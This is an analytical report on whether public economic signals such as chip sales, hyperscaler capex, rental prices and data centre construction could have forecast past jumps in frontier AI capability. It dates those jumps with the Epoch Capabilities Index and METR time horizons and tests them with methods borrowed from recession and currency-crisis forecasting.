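# Which public economic signals forecast jumps in AI capability, judged against the past record

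## How spending on AI turns into new models

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) build their models with large numbers of specialised chips, housed in data centres that can each use as much power as a small city. Many of the companies that make, buy and house those chips are publicly traded, so they publish their sales and spending every quarter. AI developers also publish job adverts and the prices of their models. Outsiders can therefore track much of the spending on AI without access to the developers' research.

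Governments, AI companies and safety researchers could use advance warning of dangerous AI abilities, such as skill at breaking into computer networks, because people need time to prepare defences. A capability jump occurs when frontier performance, meaning the best that any released model has reached by a given date, rises clearly faster than its previous trend. The question is whether someone who read only public economic data could have known that a jump was coming.

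### The signals and their publishers

Chip sales are the most regular source. Nvidia, the market leader in AI chips, reports its results about three weeks after each quarter ends. It announced its results for the quarter ending 25 October on 17 November, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Nvidia put its data centre revenue for that quarter at $107.6 billion, up 110% from a year earlier.

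Capital spending, or capex, is the money a company spends on long-lived assets such as data centres, servers and chips. The biggest spenders are the hyperscalers, the largest cloud and data centre companies: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and, in some counts, Oracle. They report capex in quarterly filings, which US rules require within 40 days of the quarter's end. US agencies also publish a monthly series on data centre construction and a quarterly one on computer equipment. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) list these series in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a US Federal Reserve note, and caution that company capex and the equipment figures both include spending unrelated to AI.

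The research firm SemiAnalysis publishes monthly contract prices for renting AI chips, and the Taiwanese news site cnyes reported the November 2026 figures in early December. Job advertisements are public as soon as companies post them, whereas the official monthly count of US job openings covers whole industries. The API price is the posted price developers pay to use a model, usually per million tokens (pieces of text). Changes to it are public the same day, though Soto and colleagues note that large customers may pay a different price under private contracts. Share prices and bond yields change by the minute.

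A signal that is published quickly does not necessarily give early warning. Share prices are public immediately, but they can forecast a jump in capability only if traders already have some idea that it is coming. Quarterly figures for chip orders are weeks old when they appear, but they could still come out a year before the model trained on those chips.

### From chip order to release

Spending on AI has to be turned into compute, the amount of calculation available for training or running AI models, before it can lead to more capable models. Turning money into compute is a slow process.

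The earliest sign of AI spending appears before any customer receives a chip, when Nvidia reserves components and factory capacity. Nvidia reported that these commitments rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in the quarter to July 2026. They reached $390 billion a quarter later, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Manufacturing takes a few months. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI hardware, assumes that factories finish the silicon about ten weeks before a chip's sale and begin final packaging about eight weeks before it.

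Customers wait longer than that because they have to queue. *Nvidia B300 Orders Now Face Waits of Up to 40 Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) gives waits of 26 to 40 weeks for new orders of Nvidia's B300 chip and 14 to 26 weeks for the GB300, which comes in complete racks. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives about half a year as the usual wait for a large purchase. Delays to new designs can add to the wait. In April 2026, the market research firm TrendForce (2026) trimmed its forecast for the year's chip shipments, mainly because of delays to Nvidia's Rubin generation.

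The chips go into data centres, which Epoch AI estimates take one to two years to build if they cost a few billion dollars and two to three years if they are very large. Build times vary widely. The developer xAI finished its Colossus site, where it trained its model Grok 3, in 122 days. Among the gigawatt-scale sites that Epoch AI follows, the time from construction to operation ranges from just over a year to about 3.6 years, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). Electricity is often the slowest part. Lovely (2026), in *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?*, puts the building shell at 18 to 24 months in most US markets and the average national wait for power at four years. Companies usually order chips during construction, so the wait for chips overlaps with the building time and the two can't simply be added together.

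After delivery, technicians install and connect the chips until they work as one cluster. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that this took about three months, and by late 2025 it said the work took weeks. Because sales are growing so fast, even a short delay affects a large share of all existing hardware. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total sales up to the end of 2025 at the equivalent of 20 million H100s, an older Nvidia chip used as a common unit. If chips start running one quarter after their sale, about 16 million of those were in use at that date. If they take two quarters, the number falls to 12 million, which means two-fifths of all the AI compute ever sold was still idle.

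The developer's researchers then run experiments, mostly small trial runs that compare methods. Next they train the model, adjusting billions of internal numbers until it predicts its training data well. This takes weeks to months (Epoch AI uses two months in a worked example). Further, more targeted training, called post-training, turns the result into a usable product, for instance by rewarding good answers. Finally, the developer privately tests the model for faults and dangerous abilities. Developers seldom publish dates for any of these steps, but OpenAI says that GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, seven months before its release in March 2023. Companies now release models much more often, so the gap between training and release is probably shorter today, but outsiders can't measure it.

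| Step | Rough duration | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Chip order to delivery | 3 to 9 months | Supply commitments and sales, every quarter |
| Data centre construction | 1 to 3 years, partly alongside the chip order | Permits and satellite images, from the first months |
| Installation of the cluster | Weeks to 3 months | Little, until the owner reports new capacity |
| Experiments | Continuous | Almost nothing |
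| Training | Weeks to months | Almost nothing |
| Post-training and private testing | Months; 7 for GPT-4 | Almost nothing, apart from leaks |
| Release | A day | The model, its API price and its test scores |

By these figures, a chip order comes about nine months to two years before the model it makes possible if the building is already finished. Measured from groundbreaking, the range is more like eighteen months to four years. Both ranges are rough sums that include an uncertain estimate for the private steps. They are so wide that a surge in orders could at best point to a period when a jump in capability is more likely, and hardly to a specific quarter.

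Outsiders can follow the construction stage in some detail. Epoch AI uses permits and satellite images of cleared land to date the start of work, then assumes 150 days between a finished roof and first operation unless cooling or power equipment is still missing. Contracts can appear even earlier. In August 2026, Nvidia agreed to guarantee leases for an OpenAI campus in Ohio. The first buildings there should enter service in Nvidia's fiscal year 2029, which begins in early 2028. In early 2026, CoreWeave had contracts for more than 3.5 gigawatts of power but only a little over 1 gigawatt in use, according to Futurum's *CoreWeave Q1 FY 2026*.

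A project that is spotted early may still finish late or not at all. OpenAI withdrew from an expansion of its site at Abilene, Texas, which Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* cites as an example of plans changing after construction has begun. Fortune (2025) reported that CoreWeave lowered its 2025 capex forecast from $20–23 billion to $12–14 billion while one of its data centre builders was running late. Epoch AI opened its public database of sites only in November 2025 (*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, 2025), so forecasters in 2023 or 2024 did not have it, even if its dates now line up well with earlier jumps in capability.

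### Four reasons why spending and capability might move together

If chip sales rise and a much better model appears around the same time, at least four explanations fit. They predict different orders of events.

**Spending causes capability.** More money buys more compute, and more compute trains better models. Orders should rise first, then construction, then capacity in service, and capability should jump last, after roughly the delay just described. Rented chips are an exception. Epoch AI estimates almost no wait for them on budgets up to about $30 million, so rental prices could move only weeks or months before a release. This account is probably partly right, since compute correlates strongly with capability and the compute behind frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year, by Epoch AI's figures.

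The link between total spending and any particular model is loose. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI alone used 10% to 15%. The rest went to recommendation systems, smaller developers and other uses. Compute can also change hands without a chip sale, as when xAI agreed in 2026 to rent its entire Colossus 1 site to its rival Anthropic. A developer can move chips from serving customers to training, or find a better training method and apply it to the hardware it already has. A jump in capability that began in any of these ways would not follow a surge in chip orders.

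**Insiders spend because they have seen unreleased results.** In this account, a developer finds privately that a new method works, and it or its partners rush to buy compute before the public hears of the result. Spending would again come before the release, but by months, and it should rise first at companies with access to the result. The lead time helps to separate this account from the previous one. If orders surge three months before a release and delivery takes six, the new chips cannot have trained that model. The distinction matters less to a forecaster than to an economist, because spending on inside knowledge would be a real warning even though it did not cause the advance. The idea remains a plausible conjecture because companies do not publish the dates of internal results alongside the dates of their orders.

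**A released model creates demand.** In this account, the jump in capability comes before the economic signals. A better model attracts customers, its developer needs more chips to serve them, chip rental prices rise, and investors pay for new data centres. This account has the clearest example to support it. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and Nvidia's AI-related sales then rose more than fourfold in 2023, which Epoch AI attributes to the success of ChatGPT and similar models. Something similar seems to have happened in early 2026, when demand for coding models helped Anthropic's annualised revenue grow from $9 billion to $30 billion in one quarter. The hourly price of AI chips rose by about 30% that year, and Epoch AI considers Anthropic and OpenAI the most likely cause.

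**Spending and AI capability share an upward trend.** Hyperscaler capex has grown by a fairly steady 70% a year, and AI performance has also risen year after year. Any two series that climb like this will look closely related on a chart, even if they are unrelated. If the shared trend is the whole explanation, neither series should lead the other, and shifting one by six months in either direction should leave the match about as good. Only departures from the trend could count against this explanation, such as an unusual burst of orders before an unusual burst of capability.

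The accounts can also be true together. ChatGPT attracted money that paid for data centres, and later models were trained in them. In that case, the 2023 surge in chip sales resulted from one model and helped make later ones possible, so a forecaster who is free to choose which release to compare it with can present it as either a lagging or a leading signal.

### The ordering in the Federal Reserve note

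Economists who study general-purpose technologies, such as electricity or the computer, describe a sequence in which capability improves and costs fall, then firms adopt the technology and invest in it broadly, and then, often years later, productivity and employment respond. Soto and colleagues organise all their indicators around this sequence, which they take from Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1995) and Lipsey and colleagues (2005). They leave the question of whether AI is a general-purpose technology to others. If the sequence holds for AI, a rise in investment reflects capabilities that already exist rather than giving warning of new ones.

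Results from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Takeoff Tracker* also fit this order. It follows twelve measures of economic impact and deliberately leaves out more speculative leading indicators. Five of the twelve show mild or strong evidence of a shift towards explosive growth, and all five concern equipment, software and research, electricity generation, or capital's share of income. Growth in output and productivity shows no break even though AI capability has advanced quickly, so those series would not have forecast any of the jumps so far.

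The general-purpose-technology sequence mainly describes the firms that use a technology, but the firms that make it matter more for a warning system. A bank that buys AI services in 2026 is responding to models it can already try, while a developer that leases a campus for 2028 is paying for models that do not exist yet, even if the success of its current ones persuaded the lenders. Soto and colleagues allow for such early spending when they call data centre construction a leading indicator, because the buildings go up before the computers go in. In their account, however, construction leads demand for computing, and their note does not test whether it also leads capability.

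## Choosing and dating the capability jumps

A forecaster has to date the jumps in capability before testing whether construction or any other signal leads them. That requires a measure covering several years of models. A single benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks, rarely lasts that long because it is often too hard for one generation of models and too easy for a later one. Two measures span the generations: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which merges many benchmarks into one score, and the time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

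### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The ECI borrows its statistics from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. Each model has a capability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The score that a model should get on a benchmark is then

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

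A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty (145.4): WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21. A model that improves from 140 to 150 on the ECI should rise from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, but from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

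A computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once from a table of test results. The current version covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models, each with at least four scores. The calculation doesn't use release dates or training compute, so any link between the ECI and spending can't have come from the formula itself.

The scale is arbitrary: Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places other models relative to them. When the index launched, Epoch AI estimated that a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

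The index depends heavily on which benchmarks go into it. Many of them test mathematics and programming, and developers can train their models to do well on popular tests. Epoch AI takes each model's best result across settings such as thinking effort, so part of a gain may come from letting the model work longer.

For most frontier models of 2025, the 90% interval extends about two points either side of the estimate, widening to about three points for the newest models in the data and four or five for GPT-4. One reason is that a benchmark gives little information about models that have nearly mastered it. Using a simplified version of the index, *A benchmark is a sensor* estimates that a 50% score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, determines a model's ECI to within 0.75 points, while a 95% score determines it only to within 4 points.

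Epoch AI leaves models from before 2023 out of the standard index because they have too few test results. Old scores can also change because each new batch of results shifts the whole fit. *Our latest work* reports that Epoch AI moved the index to a new statistical model in November 2026. Combining scores from different versions could therefore create a jump that never happened.

### What the time horizon adds

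A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that the model completes 50% of the time. METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs each model on the same tasks. It then fits a curve to the model's success rate as the tasks get longer and finds where the curve crosses 50%. Unlike an ECI score, the result is in familiar units. GPT-4's time horizon was about 5 minutes, and OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, had a time horizon of about 39 minutes.

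METR's time-horizon estimates are less certain, though. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, has a time horizon of 289 minutes in Epoch AI's copy of METR's results, with an interval from 109 to 1,225 minutes (roughly 2 to 20 hours). *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four growth curves to the data, some steady and some accelerating, and finds they match the past equally well.

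The two measures also overlap, because METR's time horizons are among the 59 benchmarks listed in Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that test designers choose tasks with current models in mind, so a speed-up in both measures could come from how people build tests. That possibility is hard to rule out. Agreement between the ECI and the time horizon is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent measures would be.

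### The table of events

The table uses Epoch AI's scores as they stood on 1 September 2026. The gain is the rise in frontier performance during the quarter, calculated before rounding. A quarter counts as a capability jump if the gain is at least 5 points.

| Quarter | Best model by the end of the quarter | ECI | Gain | Jump? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 | About +7.2, from an older fit | Counted separately |
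| Q2 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 | 0.0 | No |
| Q3 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 | 0.0 | No |
| Q4 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 | 0.0 | No |
| Q1 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 126.5 | +0.3 | No |
| Q2 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | +3.5 | No |
| Q3 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 | +6.6 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | +6.0 | Yes |
| Q1 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.6 | +2.0 | No |
| Q2 2025 | o3-pro | 147.5 | +2.9 | No |
| Q3 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | +2.5 | No |
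| Q4 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | +5.1 | Yes, barely |
| Q1 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 | +3.5 | No |
| Q2 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | +3.9 | No |
| Q3 2026, to 13 August | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 0.0 so far | Incomplete |

The average quarterly gain over the 13 complete quarters after GPT-4's release is 2.8 points, so the threshold is a little under twice that. After Fable 5, no model released by mid-August 2026 beat its score; the closest was Claude Opus 5, at 161.6. By mid-November two later models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, led the index. Their scores come from the new statistical model, so we can't simply enter them in the next row.

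The two jumps in late 2024 are the most secure. They came from OpenAI's o1 series, the first reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score is fixed at 130 by definition, so all the uncertainty in the Q3 gain comes from o1-mini's score. That score's interval implies a gain of 3 to 8 points, and a gain at the low end would not count as a jump. But over both quarters together the frontier rose by 12.7 points, with an interval of 10.9 to 13.7, so a large advance in the second half of 2024 is much more certain than how it was split between the two quarters. The two jumps are also closer to one event than to two independent ones, because the same series of models produced both.

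The jump in Q4 2025 is doubtful. GPT-5, released on 7 August, and GPT-5.2 Pro, released on 11 December, both sit almost exactly on the straight line that Epoch AI fits to reasoning models. The frontier made about four months of ordinary progress between those dates, but nearly all of it was recorded in Q4. In an older version of the data, without GPT-5.2 Pro, the gain for that quarter is only 4.0 points.

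Calendar quarters can also split a burst of progress in two. Between 4 February and 23 April 2026 the frontier rose by 6.6 points, as much as in Q3 2024, but the end of March divides the rise into two smaller gains. Part of the rise was catching up, since the frontier started about two points below Epoch AI's trend line. Fixed quarters are still safer, because a forecaster who can move the window after seeing the results can usually find a jump where they want one.

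GPT-4 needs separate treatment because the standard index starts with it. Epoch AI extended the index backwards using looser data requirements, and that version puts GPT-3.5 at 118.6 and GPT-4 at 125.8, a gain of 7.2 points, though the intervals overlap (104 to 122 and 115 to 133). Epoch AI also dates GPT-3.5 to March 2022, so the gain took a year. GPT-4 was a large step, but the data can't establish that progress had sped up. It was still unusually far ahead of its rivals, leading the index for about a year, whereas later leaders have lasted a median of about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

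METR's measure would produce a different list. If a jump means a doubling of the best time horizon within a quarter, Q2 2024 (from 8.6 to 18.7 minutes) and Q4 2025 (from 137 to 289 minutes) qualify. The time horizon rose by only 19% in Q3 2024, when the ECI had its largest jump. METR's measure gives some support for counting Q4 2025 as a jump, though Claude Opus 4.5's very wide interval limits how much. The rest of this report uses four events, GPT-4 in Q1 2023 and the three ECI jumps, and gives most weight to late 2024.

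### When the 2024 acceleration began

The table dates individual releases. Epoch AI has also tried to date the change in the underlying trend, and its estimates span six months.

The earliest date, 8 April 2024, comes from fitting two straight lines that meet at a single break. Epoch AI tried 5,000 possible break dates on the frontier models released between late 2021 and late 2025, and kept the one with the smallest errors. The ECI frontier rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 afterwards, which Epoch AI describes as a 90% acceleration. When Epoch AI resampled the data, two lines beat a single line about 80% to 90% of the time, depending on the statistical criterion. The date of the break is much less certain, with a 90% interval from March 2023 to August 2024.

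One data point may have pulled that date forward. The older dataset gives Gemini 1.5 Pro a score of 132.3 and a date of May 2024. In the September 2026 data, the May version scores 127.2 and an improved version from September 2024 scores 132.7. The older dataset seems to have paired the later version's ability with the earlier version's date. If so, it places some of the autumn's progress in the spring. Under the 5-point rule, the older data would move the first 2024 jump from Q3 to Q2.

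METR's time horizon has a later break. Epoch AI puts it in October 2024, with a 40% acceleration.

A third approach divides the models by type. Epoch AI fits one line to reasoning models, starting with o1-mini in September 2024, and another to the rest. The frontier advanced by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. The reasoning line also starts with a step up, about five points above the other line on the same day. Here the researchers chose the September date when they decided which models to put in each group, rather than estimating it.

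Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether the split by type predicts progress better than other descriptions do. It compared eight curves:

- a single straight line
- separate lines for reasoning and other models
- a line that may bend once
- five curves that speed up smoothly: a line with a logarithmic term, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential, and a hyperbola that goes to infinity at a finite date

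The researchers fitted each curve to the early data and measured its error in predicting later models. They repeated this, adding one observation each time, until the data ran out. Their main measure was the error over the following six months. They also prepared the data in four ways, partly because more frequent releases can look like faster progress, and checked whether dropping single points changed which curve predicted best.

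They did this for four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML. For the first three, separate straight lines for reasoning and other models fitted better than a single line and were the best description overall. The WeirdML index showed no acceleration, and a single line fitted it best. WeirdML allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their recent training on such conditions. The WeirdML data also include only about a year of models from before the reasoning era, so the test could easily have missed a change.

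The comparison makes it likely that progress accelerated in mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers automatically, so developers can train models by rewarding correct ones. It gives much less reason to expect the same acceleration elsewhere. The date is also uncertain, because several of the smoothly accelerating curves fit individual measures nearly as well. If one of those curves is right, progress sped up gradually, with no specific starting date.

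The dispute changes the measured lead time of any signal. If chip orders had surged in January 2024, the surge would have come three months before the April break, eight months before o1-mini, and nine months before the October break in the time horizon. Any lead time measured against the 2024 acceleration is therefore uncertain by about six months, and the formal interval for the April date would justify a wider margin. These dates are too imprecise to support a claim that one signal gave three months more warning than another.

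### Jumps that an average hides

A single score can stay close to its trend while one dangerous skill improves much faster. The clearest case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes how Anthropic limited access to a few large technology companies because of the model's skill at attacking software.

Epoch AI measured cyber ability with a cyber version of the ECI. Its usual method for a single subject, described in *Domain-specific ECI*, keeps the difficulties and slopes from the main index and re-estimates each model's capability from that subject's benchmarks alone. For the cyber version, Epoch AI added about fifteen specialised tests, mostly of writing exploits, which are programs that use a known software flaw to attack a system. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts Mythos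 Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, was two to three months ahead.

Government testing supports the finding. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above that trend.

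The evidence is weaker for finding flaws than for exploiting them. The July issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 large organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software flaws in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. However, Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of its models to the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much effort. In curl, which is heavily checked software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

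It is less clear how far the model's general ability had also jumped. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* argues that Anthropic achieved at least half a year's normal progress in two months. But according to the notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI from a mix of internal and public tests, so its scores can't be compared directly with scores on Epoch AI's scale. Claude Fable 5, the public version of the Mythos model, allows a rough check. It scored 162.5 in June, less than a point above the previous leader and close to the trend. If a model with that score had appeared on 7 April, it would have been about three points above the trend line, or two and a half months ahead. That lead is much smaller than the estimated lead in cyber ability.

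Mythos Preview is therefore a narrow jump that does not appear in the main table. A safety team concerned mainly with attacks on computer networks could reasonably treat Q2 2026 as a separate event. Economic data are especially unlikely to give warning of a narrow jump, because chip orders look the same whether the developer will use the chips to improve a model's writing or its hacking.

### Internal dates and release dates

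The table gives release dates, but a model exists inside the company for some time before release. Mythos Preview had an early internal version before the stronger one that selected companies received in April. The public got Fable 5 on 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement. Both dates fall in Q2 2026, so using the earlier one would not move the gain to another quarter, although a difference of a few weeks near the end of a quarter easily could.

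The best date for a jump depends on the danger. Criminals can't misuse a public model until it is released, so the release date fits that concern. But a model can be stolen, or cause harm through use inside the company, as soon as it works. The date it first worked internally also matters for judging whether inside knowledge could explain a signal.

Release dates are the only dates available for every event, so lead times have to be measured from them. This can make a signal look earlier than it was. For example, a signal that moved in December 2022 would have come three months before GPT-4's release but four months after OpenAI finished training it.

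## How to test whether a signal comes first

Economists have tried for decades to forecast recessions and currency crises from public data. As with jumps in AI capability, the events are rare, much of the data arrives late, and most series in a growing economy rise together. Several forecasting methods fit past events well but predicted new ones badly, and a fair test of AI signals has to guard against the same failure.

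### Using the figures that people had at the time

In business-cycle research, a leading indicator is a data series that usually changes direction before the wider economy does. The best-known US example is a monthly index that combines ten such series, including factory working hours, building permits, new orders and share prices.

Diebold and Rudebusch (1991), in *Forecasting Output with the Composite Leading Index*, tested whether the index could have helped a forecaster at the time. Earlier studies had used data that statisticians had corrected after the fact, so Diebold and Rudebusch used real-time data, the figures available when each forecast was made. The index substantially improved forecasts of industrial production with the corrected data, but the improvement disappeared with real-time data, and forecasts from past production alone were often the best.

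The corrections can be large. US statisticians first put the growth of industrial production in the second half of 2007 at 0.8% a year, and later at 2.2%. Heij, van Dijk and Groenen (2009), who give this example in *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Real-Time Data*, repeated the real-time test for 1989 to 2009 and got a better result, so even a well-studied index can work in one period and fail in another. The index reduced the average squared error by 10–15% compared with forecasts from past production alone, but it gave no such gain for a broader measure of current economic activity.

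Heij and colleagues compared each forecast with the latest corrected figures, because a forecaster wants to know what happened. By the same logic, the best current ECI scores can date the jumps in capability, but the signal must use only figures that were public when the warning would have gone out. Posted prices and share prices mostly stay as first published, but official construction figures are revised later, and some AI datasets include figures for years before the datasets existed.

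Hindsight can also affect the choice of series. Statisticians have changed the components of the US index over the years, so McGuckin and Ozyildirim (2004) tested the index as originally published separately from versions with fixed components. Similarly, someone who picks AI signals in 2026 already knows roughly which series rose before the jumps, an advantage that a forecaster in 2023 did not have.

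### Comparing growth rates

Unrelated series that share a trend will correlate, so a correlation between AI spending and AI performance could be misleading. *Granger Causality*, part of the manual for the statistics program EViews, gives the example of the UK death rate and the share of marriages held in the Church of England.

Across the 13 complete quarters from Q2 2023 to Q2 2026, the frontier ECI score has a correlation of 0.98 with the quarter's number (1, 2, 3 and so on). Any series that climbed steadily over those years, even one unrelated to AI, would correlate with the ECI about as strongly.

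Using growth rates removes much of this false agreement, but not all of it. Quarterly gains in the ECI still have a correlation of 0.58 with time, because progress sped up in 2024. A signal whose growth happened to speed up over the same years would look related to capability. Comparing each quarter's growth with the previous quarter's is safer.

### Granger's test

The economist Clive Granger proposed a way to check whether one series helps to predict another. Granger (1969), in *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods*, starts from a forecast that already uses the target's own past. The signal passes if adding its past makes the forecast errors smaller. With two quarters of history for each series, the equation for AI would be

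gain(t) = a + b₁ × gain(t−1) + b₂ × gain(t−2) + c₁ × signal(t−1) + c₂ × signal(t−2) + error

Here gain(t) is the rise in the frontier during quarter t, and signal(t) is the growth in a measure such as chip sales. If c₁ and c₂ are both zero, the signal does not improve a forecast based on past gains alone.

Economists call a positive result "Granger causality", but it shows only that the signal helps with prediction. Granger pointed out that a third series can drive both of the others and make one appear to cause the other. Inside knowledge of a research advance could have this effect, though the chip orders it prompted would still be a usable warning.

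Three other difficulties matter more here:

- **Drift.** The test assumes that each series is stationary, meaning that its average and variability do not change over time. Few AI series come close.
- **Coarse data.** If one series leads another by one month but the figures come every two months, the two can appear to move together. A rise in chip rental prices six weeks before a release will often fall in the same quarter as the release.
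- **Measurement error.** Anderson, Deistler and Dufour (2016) show that noise in the data can create Granger causality where none exists, although a small amount of noise does only a little damage. The noise in the ECI is not small, since the interval around a typical score is wider than the average quarterly gain.

The shortage of data is an even bigger problem. The equation has five coefficients, and setting aside two quarters of history leaves 11 observations to estimate them from. With so little data, an equation can fit the past closely by accident. Ashley, Granger and Schmalensee (1980), who studied whether advertising drives consumer spending, argued that the best evidence comes from forecasts of data not used to fit the equation. With only 11 observations, a researcher can hold back almost none for such a test.

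A formal Granger test of AI signals would therefore mean very little at present. Its central requirement is still useful: a signal should get credit only for what it adds to a forecast based on past capability.

### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

*Leading Indicators of Currency Crises* (Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart, 1998) uses a simpler method that suits rare events better. It follows 15 monthly series in 20 countries and counts a warning when a series passes a threshold, such as entering the most extreme 10% of its values for that country. A warning is correct if a currency crisis follows within 24 months.

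Every month then belongs in one of four groups. The numbers here come from a later test of the method by Berg and Pattillo (1999), in *Are Currency Crises Predictable?*:

| | Crisis within 24 months | No crisis within 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | A = 31 (correct warnings) | B = 52 (false alarms) |
| **No warning** | C = 91 (misses) | D = 286 (correctly quiet) |

Kaminsky and colleagues summarised the four groups with the noise-to-signal ratio:

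noise-to-signal ratio = [B / (B + D)] / [A / (A + C)]

The ratio divides the share of calm months with a false alarm (15% here) by the share of pre-crisis months with a correct warning (25%), which gives 0.61. A perfect signal scores 0, and a signal that is equally likely to be on in calm and pre-crisis months scores 1. A signal that is always on also scores 1, so warning more often does not by itself improve the ratio.

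*Early Warning System* (Goldstein, Kaminsky and Reinhart, 2000) applied the method to 87 currency crises in 25 countries, with encouraging results. An overvalued currency was the best monthly signal, with a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.22. A crisis followed 62% of its warnings, compared with a base rate of about 27%. Falling share prices had a ratio of 0.46. Falling bank deposits had a ratio of 1.32, which means they gave warnings more often in calm periods than before crises.

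However, the ratio can favour a signal that often gives no warning. *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?* (Edison, 2000) ranked 21 signals in 28 countries. Currency overvaluation again had the best ratio (0.26), but it gave no warning before 56% of the crises. Weak exports had a much worse ratio (0.60) but gave at least one warning before 72% of crises. A safety team that worries more about missing a jump than about losing a week to a false alarm might prefer a signal like weak exports, so a fair score needs the share of jumps caught as well as the ratio.

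Edison also had trouble reproducing the original results. High real interest rates gave a warning before 89% of crises in the original study, but before only 37% when Edison applied the same method to the same IMF database. Later data corrections and different treatment of missing months may explain part of the gap. The crisis dates also changed as data were added, because the definition of a crisis depended on the average and spread of the whole sample. Malaysia had five crises in the data up to April 1995, but only one, in 1997, once the data ran to 1999. A fixed threshold of 5 ECI points avoids that problem, though Epoch AI's revisions to the scores can still move a quarter across the threshold.

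Berg and Pattillo tried to recreate the position of a forecaster just before the Asian crisis of 1997. They set the thresholds for their signals with data up to April 1995 and applied them to the period from May 1995 to December 1997. They combined the signals into an estimated probability of crisis and counted a warning whenever it passed 25%. The system gave warnings in only a quarter of the pre-crisis months. It was still better than guessing, since a crisis followed 37% of the warnings and 24% of the months without a warning. The two rival models they tested gave no useful forecasts.

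Their table also shows why plain accuracy is a poor measure. The system was right in 69% of months, while someone who never gave a warning would have been right in 73%.

Berg and Pattillo suspected that the good results on older crises came partly from searching through many possible signals when there were few crises to explain. Kaminsky and colleagues had also chosen each threshold to give the lowest noise-to-signal ratio on the same data they used to test the signals. They had more than 70 crises, but AI has had only three jumps, so tuning a threshold on them can make almost any series look like a good signal.

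### The window and the part played by luck

The table of quarterly gains has three jumps in 13 complete quarters: Q3 2024, Q4 2024 and Q4 2025. The length of the window, meaning the period after a warning in which a jump counts as a success, makes an enormous difference. Consider a forecaster who knows nothing and gives a warning every quarter:

| Window after the warning | Quarters scored | Followed by a jump |
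|---|---|---|
| Next four quarters | 10 (Q2 2023 to Q3 2025) | 9 (90%) |
| Next two quarters | The same 10 | 5 (50%) |
| Next two quarters | 12 (Q1 2023 to Q4 2025) | 5 (42%) |
| Four to six quarters later | 11 (Q2 2022 to Q4 2024) | 7 (64%) |

With a one-year window, this forecaster looks 90% accurate, so a claim that some series "rose within a year of every jump" is almost uninformative. The last two rows use every quarter whose outcome is known and give the base rates that a real signal has to beat.

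A signal can also match the jumps by luck. Suppose it is on in 6 of the 13 quarters, which is typical for a signal that switches on whenever growth speeds up. There are 286 ways to place three jumps in 13 quarters, and in 20 of them all three fall in quarters when the signal is on. A meaningless signal would therefore match all three jumps 7% of the time.

That figure treats the three jumps as separate events. If the two adjacent jumps in late 2024 count as one, the signal has only two quarters to match, and the chance rises to 19%. Many economic signals also stay on for several quarters at a time. If a signal is on for a single run of six quarters, the run could start in any of eight quarters, and only one of those starts would cover every jump, which is a 12.5% chance.

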